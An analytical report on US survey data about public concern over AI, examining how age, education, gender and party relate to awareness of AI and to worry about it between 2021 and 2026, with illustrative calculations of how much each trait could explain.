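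The separate figures do make it possible to estimate how large a gap each trait could produce on its own.

### Age

Young adults used to be the least concerned age group and are now about as concerned as most others. The concern figures below come from Park. The awareness figures come from Kennedy and colleagues' 2025 report and from Gottfried and colleagues. All figures are percentages of each age group.

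| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly concerned** | | | | |
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |
| **Heard a lot** | | | | |
| December 2022 | 33 | – | – | 19 |
| June 2025 | 62 | 51 | 42 | 32 |
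| February 2026 | 61 | 52 | 43 | 36 |

Kennedy and colleagues discuss 2022 awareness only for the youngest and oldest groups. The 19% is their June 2025 figure minus the 13-point rise they report.

In the eight months to August 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. After that, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%, making them the least concerned group in 2026, while concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% to 55%. These changes roughly cancel out, so the national figure has hardly changed. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 20 points in 2024 to 4 points in 2026.

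Figures for age groups are less precise than national ones. The June 2025 survey included 761 adults under 30, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with about 3 points for each of the older groups. The June 2026 sample was about 30% smaller, so the margin for adults under 30 was probably close to 5 points. The 8-point rise in their concern between the two surveys would then have a margin of about 6.5 points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. Their 16-point rise since 2024 and the 12-point fall among people aged 50 to 64 since 2023 are well outside the margin of error.

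Turnover in the age groups can't explain these changes either. About a quarter of the adults who were under 30 in 2026 had been too young for Pew's panel in 2023. If concern among the rest had stayed at 42%, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be concerned to bring the group to 55%. About a fifth of people aged 50 to 64 had moved up from the younger, less concerned group, which would have lowered concern by only about 2 points.

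The age figures up to June 2025 offer some support for the idea that hearing more about AI makes people worry, because awareness and concern both rose more among younger adults than older ones. Between December 2022 and June 2025, the share of adults under 30 who had heard a lot about AI rose 29 points, and concern in that group rose 18 points. Among those 65 and over, the increases were 13 and 11 points.

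The latest rise doesn't fit this pattern. Young adults' awareness was 62% in June 2025 and 61% in February 2026, but their concern rose from 47% to 55% by June 2026. Their awareness may not have been completely flat, because Pew had shortened the awareness question by February and young adults may have heard more about AI between February and June. But about six in ten already said they had heard a lot, so the rise in concern seems more likely to come from what they were hearing, or what was happening to them, than from an increase in how many had heard a lot.

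Jobs are one candidate. Park reports that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. The age groups whose expectations worsened most were also those whose concern grew most:

| Change from August 2024 to June 2026, in points | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect fewer jobs | +12 | +8 | +3 | +5 |
| Mostly concerned | +16 | +4 | −9 | 0 |

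With only four groups, the two rows would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24. Fear of job losses can't be the whole explanation, because people aged 50 to 64 became slightly more likely to expect job losses but much less likely to be mostly concerned. Still, the issue seems personal for many young people. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) cites a separate poll in which 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. According to the article, research has found such losses to be far less common than people think.

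Young adults' views are also evidence against the idea that using AI reassures people. In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Yet 48% of the younger group expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of the older group. Chatbot users may still be more positive than non-users of the same age, but if using chatbots does make people more positive, the effect is too weak to make the age group that uses them most the most optimistic.

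### How much of the awareness gap age could explain

In August 2023, there was an 11-point gap in concern between people who had heard a lot about AI and people who had heard a little. One way to estimate how much of that gap could come from age is to assume that concern depended on age alone. Everyone under 30 would then have a 42% chance of being mostly concerned, however much they had heard, and everyone 65 or over would have a 61% chance.

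The calculation also depends on the age make-up of each awareness group. It uses awareness rates from June 2025 because they cover all four age groups. From youngest to oldest, 62%, 51%, 42% and 32% had heard a lot about AI, and 35%, 45%, 52% and 60% had heard a little. The calculation assumes that the groups, in the same order, make up 20%, 34%, 24% and 22% of adults. These shares are approximate, but they reproduce Pew's national figures for awareness in 2025 and concern in 2023.

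Multiplying each group's share of adults by its awareness rate gives the number of people it contributes per 100 adults. Adults under 30, for example, contribute 0.20 × 62, or 12.4, of those who had heard a lot. The expected concern rate among everyone who had heard a lot is then

(12.4 × 42 + 17.3 × 48 + 10.1 × 59 + 7.0 × 61) ÷ 46.8 = 50.7

and among those who had heard a little it is

(7.0 × 42 + 15.3 × 48 + 12.5 × 59 + 13.2 × 61) ÷ 48.0 = 53.6

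Age alone would therefore produce a gap of about 3 points, roughly a quarter of the actual gap. This estimate is illustrative because it combines figures from two surveys. It is probably a little too high for 2023, since the difference in awareness between young and old was 14 points in 2022 and grew to 30 by 2025.

The awareness quiz allows a similar calculation using survey figures from December 2022 alone. Kennedy and colleagues found that 35% of adults under 30 answered all six questions correctly, compared with 38% of those aged 30 to 49, 29% of those 50 to 64 and 18% of those 65 and over. Age alone would make people with perfect scores about 2 percentage points less likely to be concerned than those with two or fewer correct answers, but the actual difference was 11 points.

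Awareness explains little of the difference in concern between younger and older adults. In August 2023, adults under 30 were 19 points less concerned than those 65 and over. The gap would have been about 3 points if concern had depended only on whether people had heard a lot or a little about AI.

Age is no longer a good explanation for lower concern among people who have heard a lot about AI, although young adults are still the most aware. Repeating the calculation with the concern rates from June 2025 gives a gap of just over 1 point. With awareness rates from February 2026 and concern rates from June 2026, the gap is close to zero.

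In February 2026, people who had heard a lot about AI were only 2 points less likely than those who had heard a little to expect it to harm society, but age may be hiding a larger difference. Young adults were both the most aware and the most pessimistic, so age alone would have made pessimism about 1.4 points higher among those who had heard a lot. Adjusting for age would widen the difference to between 3 and 4 points, slightly more than its margin of error of about 3 points.

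### Education and gender

Americans with more education have heard more about AI and are less likely to be mostly concerned about it. The figures below are percentages of each education group. The quiz scores are from December 2022 and the rest are from June 2025.

| | Postgraduate degree | College graduate | Some college | High school or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six quiz answers correct | 53 | 46 | 28 | 14 |
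| Heard a lot | 60 | 55 | 47 | 38 |
| Mostly concerned | 43 | 46 | 53 | 54 |
| Mostly excited | 14 | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Awareness falls fairly steadily from the most educated group to the least, but concern differs mostly between people with and without a college degree. Awareness could explain only part of the difference in concern. It is 22 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. Going by the August 2023 gap, that would make their concern rates differ by 2 to 3 points, but they differ by 11. Something else about having a degree, such as the kind of work it leads to, probably matters too.

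Although graduates are less concerned about AI, people with postgraduate degrees were more likely in the same survey to rate its risks for society as high (61%, compared with 51% of those with a high school education or less). They were also more likely to rate its benefits as high (33%, compared with 20%). Someone who sees both large risks and large benefits may well choose the mixed answer to the concern question. Part of the difference in risk ratings comes from uncertainty, since 17% of the least educated group were not sure, compared with 5% of people with postgraduate degrees.

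The method used for age can also estimate how much education might contribute. If about 14% of adults have postgraduate degrees, 22% are college graduates, 28% have some college and the remaining 36% have less education, education alone would make people who had heard a lot about AI about 1 point less concerned than those who had heard a little. Education matters more for the quiz, because scores differ so much between education groups. If concern had differed by education in December 2022 as it did in June 2025, education could account for about 4 points of the 11-point gap in concern between people with the highest and lowest scores.

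Men are more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI (53% against 41% in June 2025) and less likely to be mostly concerned (45% against 55%), which could account for about another point of the gap in concern by self-reported awareness. On the quiz, 38% of men and 23% of women got every answer right, but women were more likely to choose "not sure" on each question, which may reflect a greater reluctance to guess as well as a difference in knowledge.

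### Party

Republicans used to be considerably more concerned about AI than Democrats, but the difference had disappeared by June 2025. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 31% of Democrats were mostly concerned in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (Tech Brew, 2025) puts the Republican figure about 15 points higher in 2021, or roughly 46%. That figure rose to 59% in 2023 (Mahoning Matters, *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time*, 2025) and fell to 50% in 2025.

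Concern rose in both parties between 2021 and 2023. Over the next two years it fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 5 points among Democrats, while awareness of AI kept rising nationally. If hearing more about AI pushes everyone's concern in the same direction, then either awareness also moved in opposite directions in the two parties or some other influence outweighed its effect.

Politics may have been that influence. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in February 2026, while the share among Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. Republicans may have become less concerned about AI because they trusted the government more to regulate it, and Democrats more concerned because they trusted it less.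 Pew did not test this explanation, and concern about AI in daily life covers much more than regulation.

Democrats are somewhat more likely than Republicans to say they have heard a lot about AI, by 51% to 43% in June 2025 and 53% to 45% in February 2026. On the quiz, 34% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans got every answer right, but about 30% of each party got two or fewer. Kennedy and colleagues describe the party differences as not meaningful. The gap in self-reported awareness may therefore reflect attention to AI news more than knowledge of the technology, although the quiz took place two and a half years before the June 2025 survey.

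In 2023, Democrats were 13 points less concerned about AI than Republicans. That gap alone could have made people who had heard a lot about AI roughly 1 point less concerned than those who had heard a little. By 2025, party could have contributed almost nothing to the difference. In February 2026, Democrats were more aware of AI than Republicans and also more likely to expect it to harm society (43% to 37%), so party, like age, may now hide part of any tendency for more aware people to be less pessimistic.

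### The traits taken together

The separate estimates, about 3 points for age and 1 each for education, gender and party, add up to roughly 6 of the 11 points in August 2023. This total is rough because it uses awareness rates from 2025, along with concern rates from that year for education and gender, and because adding the estimates counts some differences twice. Young adults lean Democratic, for example, so part of the apparent effect of age may be an effect of party. The total also leaves out other traits, such as income. In February 2026, 60% of upper-income adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with 44% of lower-income adults. Upper-income adults were also less likely to expect AI to harm society (33% against 40%).

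A large part of the 2023 gap could therefore come from who had heard a lot about AI, rather than from any effect of hearing about it. At June 2025 concern rates, however, the same four traits would account for only 3 or 4 points, because young adults and Democrats had become more worried. If people who had heard a lot were still 11 points less likely to be mostly concerned by then, most of the gap would have to come from something else.
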